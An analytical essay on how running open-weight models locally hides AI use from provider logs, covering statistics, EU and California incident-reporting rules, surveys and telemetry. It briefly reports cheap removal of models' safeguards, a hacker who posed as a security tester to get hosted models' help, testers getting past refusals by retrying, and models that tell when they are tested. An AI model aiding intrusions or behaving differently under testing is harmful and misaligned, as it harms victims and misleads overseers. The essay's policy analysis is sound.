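Hosted use of open-weight models is large and growing fast. Ollama's figure suggests that several million people deliberately run a model on their own machines in a typical month, even if a substantial minority of its users rely only on its servers. LM Studio and similar programs would add to this, though many people probably have more than one of these programs. Models on firms' private servers are largely uncounted, except those whose owners accidentally leave them open to internet scans. Built-in models are on many more devices, perhaps hundreds of millions, but much of their work may be brief background tasks.

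Measured in tokens, local use is probably much smaller than hosted use. If each of Ollama's 8.9 million users processed 100,000 tokens a day locally, about as much text as a short novel, the total would be 0.9 trillion tokens a day, or 3% of OpenRouter's traffic in late November. Even ten times as much would be less than a third of OpenRouter's traffic, which is only a small part of hosted use.

The average is the weak point of this estimate, because a few heavy users could change it a lot. A typical user in this example would need 80,000 days to use the forum member's eight billion tokens. Coding agents also use far more tokens than a person who asks a model to write letters. According to Ollama's chief executive, open models became good enough for coding agents around January 2026.

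Local use is very likely growing, since Ollama's monthly users doubled in about six months and downloads rose too. Its share of all AI use could still be shrinking. At Ollama's pace, its users would quadruple in a year, while OpenRouter's traffic grew 29-fold. The comparison is rough because Ollama's figure is in users and OpenRouter's is in tokens, but for Ollama's token use to grow as fast as OpenRouter's, its average user would have to process about seven times as many tokens as a year earlier.

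## What do governments, developers and researchers lose when part of the use is hidden?

Suppose that providers' logs cover 80% of a country's AI use and that 40% of the logged conversations are about work. The other 20% takes place on people's own machines, and nobody knows what it is about. If none of it is work, work makes up 32% of all use (0.8 × 40%). If all of it is work, the share is 52% (32% + 20%). The logs can't show where in this range the true share lies.

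In general, let $v$ be the visible share of use, $p$ the fraction of visible use that has some property, and $q$ the fraction of hidden use that has it. The true fraction is

$$vp + (1 - v)q.$$

Since $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the true fraction lies between $vp$ and $vp + (1 - v)$. The width of this range is $1 - v$, so it depends only on how much use is hidden. Logging ten million conversations instead of ten thousand doesn't narrow the range, because the extra visible conversations contain no information about the hidden ones.

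To get a narrower range, we have to assume something about hidden use. If work is between half and twice as common in hidden use as in the logs, $q$ lies between 20% and 80%, and the true figure is between 36% and 48%. But many people run models themselves because their documents are confidential or their subjects are forbidden, so for some topics the difference could easily be more than twofold.

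When some sessions are unlogged, the possible range for the true rate of a rare behaviour is so wide that it is nearly useless. If 20% of all sessions are unlogged and 0.1% of the logged ones are malicious, the true malicious share could be anything from 0.08% to just over 20%.

Trends are uncertain too. Suppose the visible share of use falls from 90% to 80% in a year, while work's share of logged use rises from 40% to 45%. Work's share of all use is then between 36% and 46% in the first year and between 36% and 56% in the second, so work may have become more or less common. These examples all treat $v$ as known, but nobody has measured it.

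### How misuse can grow while the logs show it falling

If the people who leave hosted models differ from those who stay, a trend in the logs can run opposite to the real one. In an example with invented numbers, everyone uses hosted models in year one, and 100,000 of 100 million sessions are malicious. In year two, malicious sessions double and ordinary use stays the same, but 70% of malicious sessions and 20% of ordinary ones move to local hardware. The logs would show malicious sessions falling to 60,000, although the true number rose to 200,000.

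| | Year one | Year two, all use | Year two, in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | 99,900,000 | 99,900,000 | 79,920,000 |
| Malicious sessions | 100,000 | 200,000 | 60,000 |
| Malicious share | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.075% |

The true rate has doubled, but in the logs the number of malicious sessions has fallen by 40% and their share by a quarter. The provider might well conclude that its safeguards were working. The safeguards may even have caused the fall, since bans and refusals can drive attackers away from a service without stopping them.

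The error arises because the two groups moved at different rates. If only 20% of malicious sessions had moved, the logs would contain 160,000 of them and give the correct rate of 0.2%. With the other numbers unchanged, the logged rate falls only if more than 60% of malicious sessions move.

Nobody knows what percentage of all AI use is criminal, because providers can't see use outside their servers. For some crimes, the percentage could plausibly be very different in hidden use than in visible use. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), modified open-weight image generators, which can run outside providers' servers, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

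Hacking may be different. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run that mainly well-resourced attackers can use them. The group comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models.

Hosted models don't always do much to stop misuse, either. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised security tests, and the two models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Someone who meets so few obstacles has little reason to switch to a local model, although Uren thinks one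 would now work just as well.

### What governments lose

Anthropic was able to warn the authorities about the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. If the attackers had run a model on their own hardware, governments would have had to rely on the victims to report the break-ins, which they might not have noticed.

Governments will probably still get some warning of new kinds of attack. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Attackers who want the newest abilities therefore have to wait or use a company's servers. Companies may still see the first cases of a new attack in their logs but miss its spread once many more people can run a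 capable model themselves. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on protecting hospitals needs to know about that spread.

Economic statistics could also become misleading. Anthropic's measure of observed exposure includes a task only if it is common enough in work-related Claude traffic. Tasks that involve confidential material are among the most likely to leave that traffic. Sokhansanj mentions researchers who used local models to remove patients' identities from radiology reports. Lawyers worry that if a provider logs their prompts, their clients could lose the right to keep those communications out of court.

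If hospitals and law firms moved such tasks to their own machines, the tasks could fall below Anthropic's minimum. Medical and legal jobs would then look less exposed to AI even as people in them used it more, and a government relying on the measure might overlook them.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

Sokhansanj mainly argues that AI policy is based on the assumption that models run on visible hardware in data centres and that regulators can identify the companies in charge. China, for example, requires labels on AI-generated content that might mislead the public, and forbids anyone to remove them. Its firewall can block foreign AI services, but it can't stop someone from bringing in a model on a disk. Licences that prohibit harmful uses have a similar weakness, because the usual penalty is to cut off access to the company's servers, which people running a model locally don't need.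 To enforce such rules on local models, authorities would have to monitor personal computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of individual rights.

This argument is convincing for rules about what people do with a model. It is less convincing for rules about how developers build and test one, because they do both before anyone can download the weights. Monitoring and incident reporting are harder to classify, since they are the developer's duties but concern what users do. The EU and California both adopted texts on them in 2025.

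The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on developers of the most advanced models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can meet these obligations by following a voluntary code or in some other way, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the obligations since August 2, 2026. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers monitoring and incident reporting. California's *SB 53* (2025) sets similar duties by law.

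| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models with systemic risk, presumed above $10^{25}$ training operations | Models above $10^{26}$ training operations |
| Duty to monitor use | Yes, by methods the developer chooses | None, but large developers must publish how they identify incidents |
| Deadline for reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
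| Start of the deadline | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | When the developer discovers the incident |

SB 53 and the EU code both apply to open-weight models. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. Under the EU code, a developer's duty to protect the weights from theft ends once anyone can download them, but the measures on monitoring and incident reporting have no such cut-off.

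The code's examples of how to monitor a model after release include privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, which requires some kind of log. Other examples are user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, and searches of public forums and known malware. A developer that offers its own product based on the model has to monitor the model in that product. A developer that only publishes weights can choose methods that work without a log, and may learn very little from them.

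The code also requires developers to tell the EU's AI Office how people have used a model, and to update the report if that use changes in a way that undermines their safety case. An open-weight developer will have to guess much of this. The code partly allows for that by asking for the developer's assumptions and uncertainties.

If a developer never connects an incident with its model, the reporting period never starts. The EU code tries to make that connection more likely by requiring developers to review police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems. However, the final report is supposed to include the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, and if the model ran locally, those may exist only on the offender's disk.

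In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) criticized a draft of the code, arguing that monitoring after release doesn't address the risks of weights that are already public. De Gregorio also warned that laws requiring developers to monitor use unfairly burden those who can't see it. The final code is less burdensome than this warning suggests, because developers can comply with searches and reporting channels, but these are a poor substitute for logs.

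SB 53 covers only very serious incidents. One type is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a model contributed to a single event that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused over a billion dollars in damage. People would notice such an event without a log, but they might need one to learn that a model was involved. Another type is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but a copy on a private laptop isn't subject to those controls.

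From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services has to produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A low number could mean that few incidents occurred or that developers discovered few of them.

Most models that run on laptops are too small to be covered by either the EU chapter or the California law. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with eight billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about $10^{24}$ operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations. California encourages developers of the largest models to report incidents with their smaller ones but doesn't require it.

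### What developers lose

Tse and colleagues' first misuse risk is that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people deploy the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular case of misuse to its source. Z.AI has some logs because it also sells access to GLM on its own servers. But these logs cover only customers who were willing to send Z.AI their text, and firms that downloaded the model to avoid this may use it quite differently.

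Ordinary faults also become harder to find. Suppose a new version of a model often confuses the invoice date with the due date in Swedish invoices. On a hosted service, many users would point out the mistake in their next message, and the provider could group their complaints when it analyses usage. If Petra Holm runs the model on the joinery's computer, she just corrects the date. The developer finds out only if somebody reports the fault or testing reveals it. The developer can then publish a corrected version but, as Tse and colleagues note, can't make anyone install it. A company that hosts the model can switch all its users to the new version at once.

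Users can also introduce faults. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless, widely used data weakened a model's safeguards. A firm that trained a model on its customer letters could weaken the safeguards without noticing, and the original developer would have no way to find out.

Developers of hosted models use their logs to improve safeguards. When users trick a model into answering a dangerous question, the developer can see the trick and block it. Knowing the tricks would help developers much less with local copies, because users can remove the safeguards. Sokhansanj describes researchers who in 2024 removed almost all the safeguards from models with up to 70 billion parameters for less than $200. Another group needed only 100 training examples and an hour on one consumer graphics card.

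The missing information would help developers decide which harmful requests to test for before they release their next model. It includes what people asked the previous model, how often, and whether the requests came from one person or thousands.

Testing can't make up for not seeing how people use a model. For NIST, the US standards agency, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held workshops with more than 250 participants. Their paper, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, explains that most tests take place in controlled conditions that leave out much of what happens in real use. A model may also answer the same question differently each time, and some models can tell when someone is testing them. Developers can improve their tests by comparing the results with what happens after release, but they have little information about local use to make that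 comparison.

### What researchers lose

Researchers lose details about tasks, and they can't always correct for the loss. Suppose 1,000 lawyers each use AI five times a week to summarise clients' files and five times a week to look up case law. Their firms then buy computers that can run a model, and the lawyers summarise the files on those instead. The providers' logs now contain 5,000 requests a week from lawyers, all about case law.

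A researcher who knew that the lawyers still made 10,000 requests in total could count each logged request twice. The total would then be right, but every request in it would be about case law. Weighting like this works only if hidden use within a group resembles visible use, so it can't recover a task that has disappeared from the data.

Comparisons between years have the same problem. If the spike in tax conversations on Claude just before the US deadline were half as high in 2027 as in 2026, people might have found Claude unhelpful with taxes, or they might have switched to a model on their own computers to keep their income details private. The logs would look much the same in both cases.

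Rao and colleagues report that some effects of AI are slow and spread over many people, so researchers may have to track these effects for years. That is very difficult if the group of people in the data keeps changing for unknown reasons.

Research on misuse already has a gap of this kind. Sokhansanj found that most studies had looked at closed models, so our knowledge of the risks of local models is largely extrapolated from closed ones. Open-weight models are also hard to follow after release because, according to *Open Technical Problems*, they often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries.

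Open models do give researchers download records, which closed models don't. Kaffee and Longpre (2025), in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*, call these a "rare empirical window" into AI adoption. They used download data to track the rise of Chinese models since early 2025 and the growing influence of small groups that compress and repackage models for other users. They argue that policymakers who watch only the training of the most powerful models miss much of where adoption happens. But download data wouldn't help with the lawyers, because they don't show what tasks a model is used for.

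### How much was there to lose?

Most outsiders have only ever had access to published figures, not to providers' logs, and critics have faulted those figures for what they leave out. For the public, the visible share $v$ is the share of use that these figures cover. Most of the figures exclude business accounts, so $v$ would be well below 1 even if nobody ran a model at home.

Rao and colleagues describe other obstacles unrelated to open weights. Companies keep much of the relevant information secret for commercial reasons. Their logs may contain personal data that they can't legally share without consent, and their privacy commitments to business customers can prevent them from sharing the rest.

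Even businesses that offer models through an API have only a narrow view of what happens downstream, according to Tse and colleagues. In Uren's example, the hacker sent requests to two companies with sophisticated safeguards, but the models treated nearly all the requests as legitimate. A criminal and a professional security tester may type the same request, and a log doesn't show which of them has the target's permission.

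Some hidden use also exists only because it is private. Sokhansanj mentions an offline chatbot that helps patients manage high blood pressure, and activists who can plan campaigns without a company or government recording their prompts. A lawyer who would never put a client's file into ChatGPT might still summarise it with a local model. Providers lose data only when people move existing work away from them, and the lawyer would never have sent them this request. The visible share of AI use still falls, but only because total use has grown, and the lawyer and the client are better off.

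### What direct tests of open-weight models can show

Anyone with suitable hardware can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission and with its safeguards removed. Governments test closed models too, but they need more help from their developers.

In its 2026 study, AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, some for technically minded beginners and others for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, did about as well as the strongest closed models released four months earlier.

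AISI also used a longer exercise called The Last Ones, in which a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again.

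In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results a few days before the weights were due for release, so the public had an idea of the model's abilities in advance. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

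In a separate assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist cleverly worded prompts.

Thorough evaluation of open-weight models is still rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews how 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 were evaluated. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed standards, and most met none.

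Test results can help us estimate hidden use. If no open-weight model can do a task, then $q$ is close to zero, and the logs of closed models cover nearly all AI use for that task. For example, AISI and CAISI tested whether models could exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The most serious outcome was a model running code of its own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the strongest closed models did it for 20 flaws on average. In July 2026, someone who wanted AI to build such an attack without human help therefore probably needed a closed model.

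This kind of evidence goes out of date quickly, because open-weight models have been only months behind. It also depends on how hard testers try. AISI says its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't look for ways to improve their performance.

Once a model can do something, a test can't show how often people use it for that. The expected number of successful attacks is

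$$A = Ns,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $s$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If we took Kimi K3's one success in ten at face value, 50 attempts would lead to five successful attacks and 50,000 attempts to 5,000. The test result would be the same in both cases.

The number of attempts depends on how many people want to attack someone, whether they know what the model can do, and whether they have an easier method. A lower cost may also encourage more people to try. AISI estimated that a full-length run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even $s$ is uncertain for real networks, because the simulated one had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had left open on purpose.

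Uren argues that governments can't keep models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos away from criminals, so they should concentrate on better security and prepare for a time when everyone has such a model on their desk. Much of that work requires only knowing what models can do, because fixing a flaw protects against every attacker who would have used it. Governments would still need evidence of actual use to decide which organisations to protect first and to find out whether their spending had reduced attacks. Tests of what models can do are even less help with ordinary work. They can show that a small model writes good payment reminders, but not how many bookkeepers use it to write them.

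## Can surveys replace usage logs?

Researchers could survey bookkeepers to find out how many write payment reminders with a model running on their own computers. A survey works the same way wherever the model runs, because the information comes from the user. But it depends on people understanding the question, remembering what they did and being willing to admit it.

### People missing from the logs

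In March 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,021 American adults for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Ipsos recruits its panel from a sample of home addresses, so people can't sign up just because they like AI. Ipsos (2026) reports that 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week, 21% had used Google's Gemini and 3% had used Claude, while 49% had used no AI service. The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, so the true figure for ChatGPT is probably between 29% and 33%.

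OpenAI's logs can't include the 49%, and they don't show which ChatGPT users also use Gemini. Survey respondents could select several services, and those who had used any selected about 1.7 on average. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), a survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners, found that 87% of respondents used several models together.

Survey respondents can also report who pays for the AI they use. Of the 373 people who used AI for work, half relied only on a personal subscription or a free service, and a third on one their employer provided. Consumer logs may therefore contain more work use than the missing business accounts would suggest, although these figures count people, not how much work they do with AI.

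Above all, people know why they use AI and what happens afterwards. In the March survey, 20% of employed AI users said AI now did parts of their job that they used to do themselves, and 15% said they had taken on tasks they wouldn't have done without it. In July, Ipsos (2026) polled 1,747 adults on topics including how much workers edit what AI produces. Petra Holm's provider would see the draft of her letter to the hotel, but not the sentences she changed before sending it.

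### Broad tasks and rough frequencies

An Ipsos survey in March listed nine kinds of task, such as writing or editing text, which 59% of AI users had tried at some point. Clio can sort conversations into thousands of groups, but few survey respondents would read a list that long. The questions on frequency were just as coarse. About a third of users had used AI on one day that week, and 16% on six or seven days. Users described their busiest day as "a little", "a moderate amount" or "a lot". These answers don't distinguish someone who sent 20 requests from someone whose coding agent sent 2,000.

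People may also disagree about what counts as using AI. Among those who said they had used Gemini, 47% had seen an AI-generated answer above their Google search results, and only 39% had typed a question into Gemini's own website or app. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, Goldschlag points out that workers may use AI inside specialised software without knowing it. Surveys would therefore largely miss built-in local models. For example, few people could report that a small model in Chrome had checked a website for scams.

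### Anthropic's survey of its own users

Anthropic ran the closest available test of survey answers against logs. In April 2026, the company began surveying a random sample of Claude users about AI and their work. It then linked their answers to usage data from mid-May to early June, randomly sampling up to 20 sessions per person and excluding anyone with fewer than five. This left about 9,700 people.

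Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, choosing from five bands between "almost none" and "nearly all". Anthropic took the midpoint of each band and compared the results with observed exposure, its measure based on usage logs. The same occupations ranked higher on both measures, but respondents' estimates were consistently above observed exposure.

Anthropic concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for". I don't think this follows, because the two measures cover different things.

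The question was about what AI could do, while observed exposure reflects what people do with Claude. A bookkeeper may believe AI could reconcile the accounts but still do it by hand or use another company's model.

Anthropic gives two other reasons why survey answers can be higher than observed exposure. First, nobody does every task in their occupation. Suppose an occupation has ten equally long tasks, and Claude's users fully automate three of them, so observed exposure is 30%. Someone whose job involves only five of the ten, including those three, could correctly answer 60%. Second, the survey mostly reached people who use AI more than their colleagues do, partly because Anthropic dropped infrequent users.

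The sample was far from typical in other ways. About 30% of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Among people in similar occupations, the share of sessions in which Claude did the task with little input was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. If half the respondents had been women, the average share would have been nearly three points lower. Anthropic could correct for this by giving women's answers more weight, but weighting can't add people who don't use Claude.

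The comparison also doesn't show how well people remember their own use. Anthropic could test this by asking people what they used Claude for last week and checking their answers against their sessions. If people forgot a third of their tasks, researchers could adjust surveys of local users to match, assuming local users forget about as much.

The survey was more informative about expectations. One in ten respondents thought they were likely to lose their job within a year. People who most often handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, which would be hard to guess from the logs. Anthropic can't rule out that enthusiasts delegate more.

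### Official surveys of firms and workers

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample contains about 1.2 million firms, of which 10% to 15% respond. According to Goldschlag, the share using AI to produce goods and services rose from about 4% in late 2023 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025, the Bureau broadened the question to cover AI "in any business function", which raised the figure to 17%, a larger increase than in the previous two years. By February 2026, the figure was 18%.

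In late 2025 and early 2026, the Bureau added a longer set of questions that covered the consequences of using AI. Among firms that used AI, 44% used it to support employees in their tasks and 10% used it to take over tasks. More than 95% of firms said AI hadn't changed how many people they employed.

Other surveys give very different estimates. Goldschlag found estimates from 9% to 78% for the share of US businesses using AI in 2025. The highest estimate came from a survey of executives that also counted robotics and autonomous vehicles. Estimates of the share of workers using AI in 2025 include 21% from the Pew Research Center and 36% from a group of academics. The government's main household survey, the Current Population Survey, has no questions about AI.

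Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, estimated that just under 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the three months before its 2025 survey. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* notes that Eurostat doesn't distinguish between ways of accessing AI. The 33% could therefore include people who use only local models, but the figure doesn't show how many.

### Does any survey ask where the model runs?

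The official surveys don't directly measure whether businesses run AI outside providers' servers. The Census Bureau's longer questionnaire lists changes that a business might have made in order to use AI, including "Purchased computing power or specialized equipment or software" and "Purchased cloud services or cloud storage". A firm that bought a powerful computer may run models on it, or may use it for something else.

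In the March survey by Ipsos, a person who used only a local model would have had to tick "Other", which 2% did, or the name of the model's developer, such as DeepSeek. The newest survey in the series, from October, is even less suited to counting such people. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), its 2,015 adult participants first read that "AI service" meant consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude, so someone who runs a model at home might reasonably answer that they hadn't used one.

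Developers are the group most likely to run their own models, but most developer surveys don't ask about it either. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at least weekly, whether "local agents or remote cloud agents". The quoted phrase apparently describes where the agent runs, so Claude Code would count as local even though its model runs on a server.

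Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* asked which tools people use to build and coordinate agents. Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, was the most common choice, at 51%. But only people who already used or developed agents saw the question, and those who chose Ollama made up about 4% of everyone in the survey. In SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, the 79% refers to developers who add AI features to their applications. Many who used open models had trouble managing infrastructure, which suggests that they ran the models themselves, though possibly on rented servers.

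The exception is State of Web Dev AI, a survey that asks about "local AI" by name. In the 2026 results, as read out on the web development podcast Syntax, 49% of respondents used it, 31% didn't but were interested, and 20% neither used it nor were interested.

| Survey | Respondents | Closest question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, 2026 | Over 15,000 developers | Use of local or cloud coding agents | 90% at least weekly |
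| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 3,758 people who use or build agents | Tools for coordinating agents | 51% Ollama |
| SlashData, 2026 | 1,494 developers adding AI to applications | Use of open or closed models | 79% open |
| State of Web Dev AI, 2026 | 7,258 developers | Use of local AI | 49% yes |

The hosts didn't believe the 49%. They thought many respondents had misunderstood the term, since a model good enough for serious programming needs very expensive hardware. They may be too sceptical, because an ordinary laptop can run a small model, and someone who had tried Ollama once could truthfully say yes. But a developer might also say yes because a coding agent runs on their machine, even if the model doesn't. In *Developer Experience Insights from the State of AI Survey*, dfberry complains that the questions blur who made a model, who provides it, where it runs and what it costs.

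The respondents weren't typical developers either. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* quotes a warning that a survey about AI probably attracts people who already use it. Stack Overflow's survey has a similar problem. It reaches people mainly through the company's own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

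### What 40 local users could tell us

Suppose a survey did ask clearly, and that 2% of adults run local models. A random sample of 2,000 adults would include about 40 of them. That is enough for a rough estimate of the share, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, or a range of 1.4% to 2.6%.

It isn't enough to describe what they do. Suppose 10 of the 40 use the model mainly for work. The range for the true share comes from a formula called the Wilson interval, which Epoch AI also uses:

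$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share in the sample, $n$ is the number of people, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.25$ and $n = 40$, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 40%. If none of the 40 used the model for legal documents, the true share could still be as high as 9%. Epoch AI (2026) adopted this formula in August because, for small groups, its earlier one could produce negative numbers or a range of zero width.

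Claude's users are one such small group. Across three surveys in March and April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 3.0%, 4.4% and 4.3% of US adults had used Claude in the past week. Each estimate rests on about 50 to 90 people. The 90% interval was 2.4% to 3.6% for the first estimate and 3.4% to 5.4% for the last. The upward trend was barely statistically significant on its own, and was not significant after correcting for the ten services Epoch AI had tested.

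Careless answers are another problem when measuring small groups. Epoch AI listed an invented service, Clarity AI, among its survey options and removed 25 of the 2,021 respondents to the first survey for claiming to use or subscribe to it. Suppose 1% of the people who don't run local models say by mistake that they do. In a sample of 2,000 with 40 real local users, they would add about 20 false ones, a third of the reported group. Nobody chose the invented service in October, so careless answers aren't inevitable.

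Finally, some people never take part in surveys. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for a February 2026 survey and a response rate of 87% among the panel members contacted. The rate drops to 3% when it also counts everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it. Pollsters can correct for age or education, but people who run a model at home to keep their data private may also be unusually likely to refuse surveys.

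### Asking about things people hide

People tend to admit more on a screen than to an interviewer, so online surveys have an advantage with embarrassing subjects. In the March survey, 10% of AI users said they had used AI for friendship or companionship, but nobody knows how many others had done so and preferred not to say.

A list experiment hides individual answers. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have used AI to plan a trip". The second sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used AI to write fake reviews". People report only how many of the statements are true for them. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.0, about 10% of people have written fake reviews with AI, but the researchers usually can't tell who.

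However, the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. If answers typically vary by about one statement, two groups of 1,000 people give a margin of error of nearly nine points, so the true figure behind the 10% estimate could be close to zero. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 77,000 people per group. Randomised response, which hides each true answer behind a coin toss or similar chance event, also needs far more people than a direct question. These methods can measure common secrets but not rare ones, and they don't help if someone lies.

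### Better official statistics

Several of Goldschlag's eleven proposals for American statistics would add questions to existing surveys. The Census Bureau's detailed Annual Business Survey, which now covers AI only occasionally and publishes the answers about two years late, would cover it every year. The Current Population Survey would ask people which tasks they use AI for and how intensively, both at home and at work. The monthly survey of job openings could ask firms how many people they had hired or laid off because of AI.

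Other proposals would connect records that already exist. If the Census Bureau linked firms' answers about AI to its employment records, researchers could see whether firms that use AI hire fewer people, without relying on the firms' own opinions. Goldschlag also wants AI companies to share data with statistical agencies and agree on one method for turning conversations into job tasks. That would make the figures on hosted use more comparable, but they still wouldn't include local use.

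None of the eleven proposals concerns where a model runs. The Current Population Survey would be a good place to ask this because it covers more than 65,000 households. If one adult in each household answered and 2% of them ran local models, the sample would include about 1,300 local users. The margin of error for a 25% share of those users would be about 2.4 points.

The survey question should ask about something people can check, such as whether the model still works when the internet is off. The Census Bureau already tests new questions in interviews, which would show whether people understood this one. Employees often won't know whether a chatbot at work runs on the firm's own server, so the Bureau would have to ask the firm.

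### Which losses surveys could repair

Surveys are best at estimating broad totals. In the earlier example, work's share of all AI use could be anywhere from 32% to 52%, because nobody knew anything about the hidden 20% of use. Surveying even 40 local users would narrow that range. If the survey estimate were that 14% to 40% of hidden use is for work, work's share of all use would be between 35% and 40%. With 1,300 local users, it would be about 37%, give or take half a point.

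This calculation treats every local user as equally active, which is its main weakness. A survey would need at least a rough measure of how much each person uses the model, and people are bad at estimating their own use.

Surveys could also identify some of the tasks that disappear from the logs. If lawyers began to summarise clients' files on their firms' own machines, a professional association could ask its members whether they used AI for this and where it ran. Its survey would reach far more lawyers than a survey of the general population. The answers could keep a common legal task from dropping out of measures of exposure to AI, though they wouldn't reveal uses the survey didn't ask about.

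Developers would gain less from surveys. A survey might show that people find a model unreliable with invoices, but probably not that it confuses two dates on Swedish invoices. Epoch AI now plans monthly surveys that ask about the past seven days, so they would also miss a week-long surge in tax questions unless one happened to cover that week.

Surveys of users are close to useless for measuring misuse, because criminals are rare and have good reason to lie. Their victims are easier to survey. A firm can report that someone broke into its network, although it may not know whether the attacker used AI.

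## Can people's own devices report use without exposing it?

Surveys depend on memory, and few people remember how often they used a model on a given day. The program that runs the model could count exactly, but the count would have to leave Petra Holm's computer without revealing what she wrote to the hotel. Engineers have tried sending plain counts, adding random errors to each device's report, and encrypting reports so that only a sealed-off program can open them.

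### What local AI software reports today

Ollama, whose program has 8.9 million monthly users, doesn't receive the text of local conversations. Text leaves the computer only when someone uses a model on Ollama's servers, and Ollama's *FAQ* explains how to switch that option off. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), Ollama may collect the app version, request counts and data about model downloads. It's unclear whether the request counts include local requests. If they do, Ollama already knows how often people use the models they download, which no outsider knows.

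LM Studio collects less. According to LM Studio (2026), the app has no telemetry, and the company receives data only when the app checks for updates or when someone searches for a model, downloads one or uses paid cloud features. An update check includes the app version, the operating system and the network address. The company could use these checks to estimate how many copies are active, but it could not tell whether anyone typed a prompt.

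Mozilla.ai's any-llm is a software library that lets programmers send requests to many models in the same way. According to *Managed Platform Overview*, it can report each request's model, time, speed and token count to Mozilla.ai after removing the prompt and the answer. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out that this works even when the model runs on the programmer's laptop. But the programmer has to open an account and use the platform's key, so local use goes unreported by default. Customers can also run Mozilla.ai's newer product, *Otari*, on their own servers, in which case the usage logs never reach the company.

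Software for running models on servers tends to report more. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* says that the program reports its hardware and type of model by default. The example record, from a machine with two Nvidia processors in Google's cloud, has a random identifier but no prompts. According to vLLM's public code, the program also sends a message every ten minutes while it runs. vLLM (2025) presumably used reports like these to find that the hours of graphics-processor time spent running its software had grown about tenfold in six months. The reports are a rare source of information about firms' private servers, although they also include rented machines.

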